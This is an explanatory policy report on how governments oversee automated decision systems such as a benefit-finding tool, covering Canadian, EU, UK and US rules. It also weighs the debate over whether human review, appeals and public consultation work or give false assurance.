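
If the department buys the tool, it can later inspect only what the contract allows. Under the draft directive, a department that uses proprietary software must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. The department must also keep every released version, because an auditor who investigates an old refusal needs the version that produced the score.

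Public buyers in Europe can use the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, which experts prepared with the European Commission's support and updated in March 2025. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier accepts duties on data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, and the buyer can check that the supplier meets them. Terms like these let an agency reject the tool or end the contract if the supplier breaches them. Without them, the agency may have to prove that it is entitled to information the supplier regards as a trade secret.

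The department could then run the tool on real records in a shadow deployment, as UNDP's team proposed for new systems. Suppose the trial covers 10,000 households, of which 600 are owed the supplement. The tool flags 500 households, and caseworkers find that 300 of these are owed it. That means 60% of the flags were correct, but the tool missed 300 eligible households, half the total.

Caseworkers who checked only the flagged households would never discover this, so they also need to check a random sample of the others. About 3% of the 9,500 unflagged households are owed money, so a sample of 500 should contain about 16 of them, enough to estimate roughly how many the tool missed. The department should also compare the tool with its existing ways of finding these households. If the tool finds no more of them for the same effort, managers have a clear reason to stop using it.

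Canada's scope guide exempts tests only if nobody uses the results in decisions about real clients, so a small pilot in which caseworkers call flagged pensioners counts as live use. This is awkward for a benefit finder, because by the end of the trial the department knows of several hundred families who are owed money, and it would be hard to justify leaving them unpaid for the sake of the trial. The department could plan from the start to contact them once the trial is over, after meeting the directive's requirements.

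### Duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so a European benefit finder would probably count as high-risk. A tool that only does preparatory work for a caseworker can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, and scoring households from their personal records probably counts as profiling.

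Article 27 requires a public body to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, it doesn't produce a score that determines the safeguards. The public body sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The Act's preamble suggests that public bodies could involve representatives of the people affected, but doesn't require it.

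Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the developer, must build a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Apart from a special rule for some biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each result.

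Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. This power to stop a system is stronger than most of the others because the agency must use it. A department that builds its own tool has the duties of both provider and deployer.

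None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, including decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A new benefit finder would therefore have to comply from December 2027. Older systems may have longer, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply.

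The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It binds US federal agencies, so it does not directly cover the state offices that run many benefits. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights or access to important government services. An agency might argue that the benefit finder is not high-impact because its score only prompts a caseworker to look at a file.

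For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight, consult users and the public, and, where appropriate, offer people who suffer negative effects a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. However, an agency's own chief AI officer, who can also stop a system, can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency has to report waivers to the budget office.

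### Overrides, notice and appeals

Once the benefit finder is running, a caseworker can override it by deciding that a flagged household needs no contact. Overriding the omission of a household from the list is harder, and caseworkers need a way to add families whom they have met or whom a local charity has mentioned. In either case, a caseworker's belief that the score is wrong is reason enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether caseworkers are usually right when they disagree with a tool.

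The draft Canadian directive requires departments to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and to use these records to find and correct faults. For example, if caseworkers in one town keep overriding the tool to add families who live in trailers, the tool may be handling those families' addresses badly.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds rights for the person affected. It expanded the protections in earlier EU rules on automated decisions, according to Privacy Laws & Business (2025). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law.

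Public bodies usually rely on a law that authorises the decision. Article 22 requires such a law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but does not list them. It expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to put one's own view and a chance to contest the decision only when the decision is based on a contract or consent. A benefit claimant's right to have a person look at an automated refusal may therefore depend on national law.

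Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London Councils, explains that human review has two functions in this area of law. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is also a safeguard that data protection law may require. The first function gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, since even a brief check might take the decision outside Article 22.

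Regulators and courts have tried to prevent this. The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a household's score might count as the decision if caseworkers refused almost every claim from low-scoring households.

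The United Kingdom loosened its version of the rule when new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. These safeguards include information about the decision and the chance to contest it and obtain human intervention.

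An appeal usually corrects the decision in one person's case and leaves the system running. A Canadian pensioner who is refused the supplement can ask the department to reconsider, then appeal to the Social Security Tribunal. The tribunal can find that she was entitled to the money, but it does not supervise the software. Complaints can reveal wider faults if someone looks for patterns in them, but a household that the tool has overlooked may not know it has a reason to complain. Pensioners' groups and local charities are more likely to notice that the tool keeps missing the same kind of person.

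### Registers, audits and withdrawal

Outside groups can only watch for such patterns if they know the tool exists. An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithmic systems a government uses. Only six of the 36 countries in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) have an open one. Canada had published an early version by late November 2025. Officials assembled it from published impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, which suggests that the government had no complete list. US agencies must update their inventories of AI uses at least once a year.

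Journalists and claimants can use a register entry to ask questions about a tool, but the entry usually gives them no power to stop it. The AI Act will go further by barring public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU's database.

An audit checks how the tool has performed in practice. For the benefit finder, auditors could repeat the check on unflagged households and compare the results by region, language and disability. They could also check whether caseworkers followed up on the flags and whether families received their money. The override log would not be enough, because it contains only the mistakes caseworkers noticed. Auditors from outside the government would depend heavily on the access the contract gives them. The draft Canadian directive also dropped an earlier requirement, subject to some exceptions, that departments release government-owned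 source code.

National audit offices generally report to parliament and make recommendations, so they rely on ministers to act. Other bodies can intervene directly. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can ban unlawful processing of personal data. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority will be able to order an agency or supplier to correct a dangerous system or withdraw it. A court can find that the agency had no legal basis for using the tool. These bodies intervene on legal or safety grounds, so if the benefit finder were lawful but useless, the department would normally decide whether to withdraw it. The department could make that decision easier by setting a minimum standard before launch, such as the share of eligible households the tool must find.

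Withdrawing a tool can also do harm, depending on what the tool does. Switching off a system that picks out people for fraud investigations spares some of them a wrongful accusation, but switching off the benefit finder would leave some families without money they are owed, unless caseworkers could find them another way. The Canadian questionnaire includes a question about whether a non-automated alternative is ready in case of a long outage, but the draft directive removed a separate requirement for continuity plans at the higher levels. If the caseworkers who used to look for these families have moved to other jobs, the department may keep a poor tool running because it has no replacement.

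## The case for automating more decisions and checking the system as a whole

Many of the safeguards in the Canadian example take staff time, because officials have to check flags, record overrides and hear complaints. Some legal scholars and economists think governments should use far less of that time on individual cases. They argue that officials are slow, inconsistent and biased, so where a system does better, involving a person in every case adds delay and reintroduces some errors. They think governments should instead check the system's overall results, including how often it is wrong, whom its mistakes hurt and whether it works better than the process it replaced.

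### Comparing software with officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that governments already run on algorithms, in officials' heads and in the procedures of committees and courts. These human algorithms are also opaque, and they often fail. An agency should therefore ask which kind works better for a particular task, and should not expect perfection from software when it doesn't expect it from staff.

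Their companion paper lists the failings of human decision-makers. Tired people forget things, most people favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and groups tend to exaggerate the biases their members share. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites research in which American judges' sentences varied with the defendant's race and decisions on disability benefits differed markedly from one official to another. It also cites an estimate that machine learning could help regulators find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules by better choosing which plants to inspect.

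Some of their other examples, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the *Challenger* disaster, are less relevant. They don't claim that AI would have prevented these, and their conditions for automation would rule out using it for such decisions. An agency needs money and expertise, a goal precise enough to write as mathematics, plenty of data on repeated cases, and data that represent the people the system will be used on. Dutch child benefit easily meets these conditions, but a one-off invasion doesn't because there are no repeated cases to provide the data. "Fairness" is too vague to serve as a goal, so the agency must decide, for example, how much accuracy it would give up to treat two groups more equally.

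If a task meets the conditions, the agency compares the system with current practice on accuracy, speed, cost, consistency, and effects on claimants and society. How much error the agency can tolerate depends on the task. Coglianese and Lai might accept a few more missorted letters if sorting became much cheaper, but they would not accept greater safety risks on oil rigs for similar savings.

They add that an agency can fix one shared algorithm more easily than it can retrain a large staff. This is true once someone has found the fault, but until then the fault can harm far more people than one careless caseworker can.

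Coglianese and Lai are closer to the UN bodies on design. They suggest that affected groups could question a system's designers through advisory committees and public hearings. They disagree with the UN bodies mostly about what happens once the system starts handling individual claims.

### Noise, bias and the bail study

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, separates two kinds of human error: bias, which pushes judgements in one direction, and noise, which is unwanted variability, as when two officials decide the same case differently. In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, though they can also reproduce discrimination present in their data or in the outcome they predict.

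*Using Algorithms in Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) summarises his argument that noise turns a legal decision into something like a lottery, because the result depends partly on who gets the file. American asylum cases are an extreme example. Over about six years to August 2025, one judge at the San Francisco immigration court granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%, according to TRAC (2025), a research organisation that analyses US government records. Some of the gap may arise because judges hear different kinds of case, but their caseloads would have to differ enormously to explain all 92 percentage points.

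Consistent decisions can still be wrong, however. TRAC (2026) reported that immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, after the equivalent of about 38% of the judges in post at the end of fiscal 2024 had resigned or been dismissed over two fiscal years. When judges refuse almost everyone, their decisions can't differ as much, but this doesn't show that the decisions have improved. An algorithm would make such a shift easier, because a government could change the outcome for thousands of people by moving one threshold.

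Sunstein's claim about noise also fits some kinds of software better than others. A fixed scoring formula always gives the same score for the same facts, but a text generator may answer the same question differently the second time, so an agency that uses one has to test it for consistency. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, thinks Sunstein's theory largely holds but warns that governments will misuse algorithms if they ignore such empirical and technical limits.

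The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained an algorithm to make that prediction from information available at the bail hearing, such as the current charge and previous convictions.

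Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may jail some people for good reasons that are missing from the data, such as their behaviour in court, and the algorithm might wrongly rate these people as safe as released defendants with similar records. The researchers dealt with this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants on average. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was known, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges. They then compared the resulting crime with that under the stricter judges.

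In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Sunstein examined the judges' errors in a 2023 lecture, which the Blog of the APA published as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023). Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 62.7% of those released were rearrested. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they treated high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge was minor, and made the opposite mistake when it was serious. In separate research, judges were also more likely to release defendants who looked well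 groomed in their mugshots.

These are large effects, but they come from a simulation in which the algorithm decided alone. They don't show what would happen if judges saw its score and could overrule it. Judges may also care about things the algorithm does not predict. And some widely used tools are much less impressive. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which 400 people recruited online, most with little or no expertise, predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, against 65% for the commercial tool COMPAS. In the paper's own tests, however, algorithms did better than people on other data and when people received no feedback on their answers.

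Bail predictions are also unusually easy to check, because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. No later event can confirm whether a claimant really was "available for work". If an agency tests its software against officials' past decisions, it will count agreement with their mistakes as accuracy. To show that the software does better than officials, the agency first needs more reliable answers for at least a sample of cases, perhaps from several experienced officials who decide them independently.

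Sunstein himself doesn't think algorithms are usually far better than people. They do better across large populations, but their predictions don't establish what will happen in an individual case, and they may lack local knowledge that someone on the spot has. A caseworker who knows the district may therefore still have a role.

### Half a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates has more ambitious plans for automation than most governments. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would run half of the federal government's sectors and services within two years and would be used "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The Cabinet later approved a first list of services to move to AI agents and a programme to train 80,000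 federal employees. The Dubai Media Office reported that the first four agents handle procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support.

The target was still in place in late November, when 17 partners joined the project (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, and the platform they joined lets federal bodies build and run agents on shared government infrastructure (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

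Officials have described people's role in different ways. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of systems that carry out a series of actions "without human intervention", but he also described AI as a partner that supports decisions. In August, Huda Al Hashimi, speaking for the project, used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Like UNDP's "human-led", the slogan may mean only that people set the goals, in which case agents could still decide most cases.

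The plan also differs from what Coglianese and Lai recommend, which is that an agency automate a task after showing that the software does better than current practice. The Emirates first chose what share to automate, and the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new systems. It has also promised to assess performance continuously, but a minister whose agent makes more mistakes than the staff it replaced would have a reason not to report it.

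### What it costs to put a person in every case

Suppose an agency decides one million cases a year and an official spends 15 minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take 250,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 150 full-time staff at 1,650 hours each.

The OECD cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. That is about two million hours, assuming 1,650 working hours per person-year. If people spent 15 minutes reviewing each of eight million cases, the reviews would use up the entire saving.

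Whether review is worth the money depends mainly on how often the software is wrong. If it gets 5% of the million cases wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors without adding any, each correction takes 10 hours of staff time. That seems reasonable if a family was wrongly refused several months of rent support. If the software gets only 1% wrong, each correction takes 50 hours, and the agency could probably help more people by spending the time elsewhere.

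Checking a sample takes much less staff time. Fifteen-minute reviews of 20,000 randomly chosen cases would occupy about three people for a year. If 5% of decisions were wrong, the sample would estimate the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, precise enough to compare the system with its predecessor or to notice that it was getting worse. But the reviewers would directly correct only about 1,000 of the 50,000 errors. The other families would benefit only if the reviewers spotted a pattern and the agency reopened similar cases.

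An agency can also cut the cost of human review by making each review very short. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and other evidence, cutting the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee would review each draft. If the five minutes include this review, the referee would hardly have time to read the transcript. A referee who agreed with the draft would sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, which would prompt an investigation of the discrepancy. Nevada would still pay for human review, but the referees might check little.

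The OECD warns that governments that wait for every unknown to be resolved will fall behind the private sector and may struggle to catch up. Delay also harms claimants, because an applicant who waits months for a correct decision goes months without the money. But the OECD advises governments to begin with uses that bring high benefits at low risk, and finds that most lack a way to measure results as a whole, including service quality and harm. This is a serious problem for the case for automation, since a government can't use results to control a system if it can't measure them.

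### Reasons, a hearing and someone who answers

Many lawyers reply that accuracy isn't enough, because a person whom the state refuses or punishes is owed reasons, a chance to be heard and someone who answers for the decision. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) criticise what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They think this argument is far too optimistic about decisions concerning people, which involve emotional and moral considerations as well as prediction.

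Article 22 of the EU's GDPR partly reflects this view, and American courts have moved in a similar direction. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely remain in the community. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examined the possible justifications for such a right and found that none supports it in general.

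Huq argues that every automated decision already involves people to some extent, because people choose the data and goals of every system. To add anything, the right must guarantee that a person makes a judgement after the machine has classified someone. That person would have to improve on the machine, and Huq thinks people usually make more errors than a good tool at tasks both can do.

Huq is equally doubtful that dignity requires a human decision-maker. A welfare claimant may have to explain her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her, and she might prefer an impersonal machine. Human decisions don't always come with reasons either, since an official's mind is opaque too and the state often acts without explaining itself. Huq admits in a footnote that he can't fully answer someone who believes a legitimate state must involve people personally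 in decisions about them, but he doesn't find the idea compelling.

The hardest case for Huq's argument is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that a person helped her, but argues that a general right to review could leave claimants as a group worse off, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. He calls this "undue process". His example is federal sentencing, where the Supreme Court made the guidelines, a very simple algorithm, advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. This is good evidence that discretion makes decisions less consistent, but it doesn't show that the sentences became less just, because the guidelines could have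 been consistently too harsh.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system should not rely on flawed training data, and it should meet common industry standards and the requirements of due process, privacy and equality. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese agrees and stresses testing systems before use and auditing them repeatedly.

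This would have done little for Taylor. Even a well-calibrated system that is right 99% of the time gets 10,000 of a million cases wrong. The people in those cases need a way to show that the system is wrong about them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for such a right, modelled on due process, in addition to controls on the system as a whole.

Huq's argument about added errors is also weaker against a right to contest than against routine review. If 40,000 people complained in the earlier example of a million cases with 50,000 errors, and half of them were right, reviewers would find an error in every second file instead of every twentieth. Even if each complaint took an hour, the work would need about 24 staff instead of 150. The agency would still miss errors affecting people who don't complain because they are ill, afraid or unaware of the mistake. Nobody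 would complain about being paid too much, either, so the remaining errors would tend to be overpayments, which Huq would count as a cost.

An agency can give reasons for its decisions, and take responsibility for them, without having a person approve each one. It can tell a claimant the facts and rule behind a refusal even if nobody read her file beforehand. The reply therefore shows that good overall results aren't enough, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each decision. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) reaches a compatible view. It concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity, and that the law should support human agency in other ways.

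The case for requiring a person is stronger when the decision is a moral one. Huq thought in 2020 that machines were unsuited to judgements with an ethical component, and to cases with too little data or no measurable outcome. His point was partly about technical limits, which have changed now that language models can argue fluently on almost any moral question. But that ability doesn't give a government the authority to leave a contested value judgement to software.

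### Whether people accept automated decisions

Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights partly by pointing to broad political support. A right to a human decision could therefore gain ground simply because enough people want one.

Many people seem to prefer human decision-makers even when algorithms perform better, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish this from a softer form, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. Learning the error rates could change the softer preference but might not change the stronger one, and officials who ignore the stronger one can lose a useful tool. Huq recounts that in 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective system for locating defective water pipes. When people made the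 choices instead, they found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Supporters of automation point to eBay, where software resolves disputes between buyers and sellers. Coglianese and Lai report that customers who have had a dispute there are more likely to return than customers who never had one. The comparison is suggestive, but people with disputes may be the heaviest users. Unlike people refused a government benefit, eBay's customers can also take their business elsewhere.

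Research on procedural justice, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, links being heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though Huq notes that later researchers have challenged the evidence. Even if the link is real, it concerns being heard, and people are not heard when an official silently approves their file. Tests of public trust should therefore distinguish being heard by an official from having one approve the file, and should also vary how long people wait. A claimant who prefers a human in a survey might choose differently if the human took three months and the software took a day.

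## The case that human review and consultation give false assurance

Some critics share the worries of the OECD and the UN bodies about unfair software that nobody is accountable for, but reject their remedies. They argue that an official's signature or a public meeting can make a bad system look safe and lead governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have turned down. Supporters of automation object to human review for different reasons, mainly that it takes time and adds errors.

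### Reviewers who miss the errors

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He uses "human oversight" to mean only people's judgement of individual cases, so his criticism doesn't cover audits or parliamentary control.

Some of the policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that officials are free to disagree with the software, or require their involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rely on officials to notice and correct the software's errors, and Green concludes from earlier research that people generally can't do this reliably. Lack of time is part of the problem. Hindi (2025), an article prompted by mistakes on online platforms, quotes Green as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight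 schedule", with many cases to get through. Lipsky's caseworkers were under the same time pressure.

Green thinks the policies also do harm by giving agencies a reason to accept flawed software. Suppose officials get 3% of 100,000 claims a year wrong, and new software would get 5% wrong on its own. No sensible agency would switch. But if managers expect reviewers to catch four in five of the software's errors, they expect an error rate of 1% and buy the software. If the reviewers actually catch one in five, the rate is 4%. The agency then makes 1,000 more wrong decisions a year than before, while its managers believe it makes 2,000 fewer.

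The 2016 Wisconsin case on risk scores may be a similar example. The court let judges keep using the scores partly because they were free to disagree with them. If judges seldom disagree in practice, that freedom helped justify using the scores more than it limited their influence on decisions.

Before an agency uses a system, Green would require it to show that software is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. He would also rule out some uses altogether.

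An agency could produce such evidence by slipping 100 results it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' ordinary workload. If the reviewers caught 30, the agency would have to defend the system on the assumption that they miss about 70% of errors. It would also need to count the correct results that reviewers overturned.

Like Coglianese and Lai, Green wants institutions to control the system as a whole, but he is much more willing than they are to let the public reject a system. Reviewers' inattention isn't evidence that the software is good, and Green doesn't conclude that agencies should drop human review and let the software run alone.

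### The person nearest the machine

A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of its operator.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control. Two of the three had spent most of their flying careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the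 sensors.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, but Elish objects to how the rules had already divided responsibility. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

The EU's AI Act could have a similar effect. If a wrong decision gets through, the supplier and the agency could both blame the overseer, the supplier because it provided a way to disregard the output and the agency because it appointed someone trained. Their defence would be weaker if the agency had given the overseer too little time, since the Act also requires the agency to provide support.

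Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off. The driver had been looking down, possibly at a streamed programme, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

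Elish accepts that society can hold only people to account, since punishing a machine achieves nothing. She objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error rather than the designer's or the manager's.

Her argument is about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and she doesn't claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the public heard of it, months of inquiries had traced it to the software.

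Wrong benefit refusals probably resemble the Therac-25 radiation overdoses more than the plane crash, because they come to light slowly across thousands of files. Frontline staff seem to be at greater risk of blame in child protection. If a child dies after a caseworker closed a file with a low risk score, the death is sudden and shocking, and the file names a single caseworker.

### What "in the loop" conceals

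In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its products as kinder to the environment than they are.

In robotics, the loop is a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. An operator who is part of this circuit can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" receives information but isn't expected to act on it. An agency that says its officials are "in the loop" can therefore suggest that they control a system when they only receive information about it. Wilson and colleagues think "on the loop" is no clearer.

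Agencies can benefit legally from this vagueness. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them one reason to add a token reviewer. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have given them another by excluding systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the GDPR doesn't protect people from decisions outside Article 22, because people can still, for example, ask to see their personal data.

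Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person in the loop has on decisions, and what evidence supports the answer. The rate at which officials override the system would be weak evidence on its own, even if an agency published it, because a rate of 1% could mean that attentive officials are checking excellent software or that inattentive ones are approving poor software. Planting errors, as described above, would help the agency tell which is happening.

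### Being asked and having power

The critics of consultation start from an older argument about housing and poverty programmes. Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In 1969 Arnstein, in *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power residents gained. Her ladder translates fairly easily to AI:

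| Rung | What people can do | Possible equivalent for a government AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to officials' plans | An advisory panel that exists to promote the tool |
| 2. Therapy | Receive lessons in how to adjust | Classes that teach claimants to trust the tool |
| 3. Informing | Learn what officials have decided | A public notice or register entry |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Surveys, interviews and hearings |
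| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials decide | A citizens' assembly that makes recommendations |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | Co-design in which the agency can't proceed alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats, or a veto | A claimants' board that can stop the tool |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | A claimants' organisation that commissions the tool |

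Arnstein called the middle rungs of her ladder of citizen participation, from informing to placation, "tokenism", and most of the participation that the OECD recommends falls there. At one meeting in New Haven, officials who had already written a funding proposal asked 300 residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic. In surveys, poor mothers repeatedly asked for small playgrounds, but most didn't know what else they could have requested. They might have chosen differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, an agency that asks claimants how to improve a fraud score won't discover that they would rather have more caseworkers.

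Yet consultation worked in one of Arnstein's examples. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who used expensive local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead.

American corporations in the 1970s and 1980s similarly involved users in designing office technology to get better products at lower cost. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), the products improved, but the process was very unlikely to give the participants any power. The UN bodies could therefore be right that caseworkers and claimants know things designers need to know, even if the critics are also right that consulting them gives them no more power than before.

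Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the misuse of participation exercises "participation-washing". When cities make workshops a condition of planning approval, for example, experts may hold them without taking residents' needs into account. Sloane and colleagues also point out that many people, such as web users whose clicks become training data, already work on AI systems without pay or consent. Caseworkers who correct a tool's mistakes could similarly end up working for its supplier without pay or consent.

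Participation is also hard to combine with a software company's need to sell one product in many places. A company might consult residents carefully in one city and then sell the tool to another, where the data and the people differ. UNDP's partner countries import many of their systems, so they have particular reason to worry about this. Sloane and colleagues want participants to be paid and able to opt out, and organisers to design each consultation for its setting. They also propose a public database of failed designs. Their ideal is long-term partnerships based on justice, but they doubt that companies can manage them.

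### Refusing a system

If participants can't stop a system, their involvement may mainly help the agency to launch it. Some researchers therefore argue that affected people must be able to refuse it. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) proposes that communities discuss whether a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, suits the problem at all, and that they gain more power to reject it. *The Right to AI* (2025) claims that everyone affected by AI is entitled to help govern it, through means such as local AI councils and public audits.

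*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which draws on a three-year collaboration with community groups and city partners in Montréal, proposes giving participants authority to make decisions at set points in a project. Documented harm could lead to a system's suspension, revision or removal, but people who don't know that a system has affected them would find it difficult to document the harm.

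A claimant could also refuse alone, by asking the agency to handle her claim without the software. This avoids the question of who may decide for others, but the agency still uses the system for everyone else. Refusing also does her little good if manual handling takes three months longer.

### Whether a weak check beats none

Defenders of human review can reply that even poor reviewers correct some mistakes. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught one error in five cut the error rate from 5% to 4%, so 1,000 more claimants got the right decision. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, removing the reviewers would only make things worse. Green's charge of false security holds only if the promise of review changed what the agency bought or stopped it from looking for better safeguards. That is plausible, but hard to establish in a particular case.

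His proposal doesn't depend on settling this, because it allows human review that is supported by evidence. Its main drawback is delay. A small government without the staff to run tests might have to keep a manual process that is even less accurate and that wouldn't have to pass the same test.

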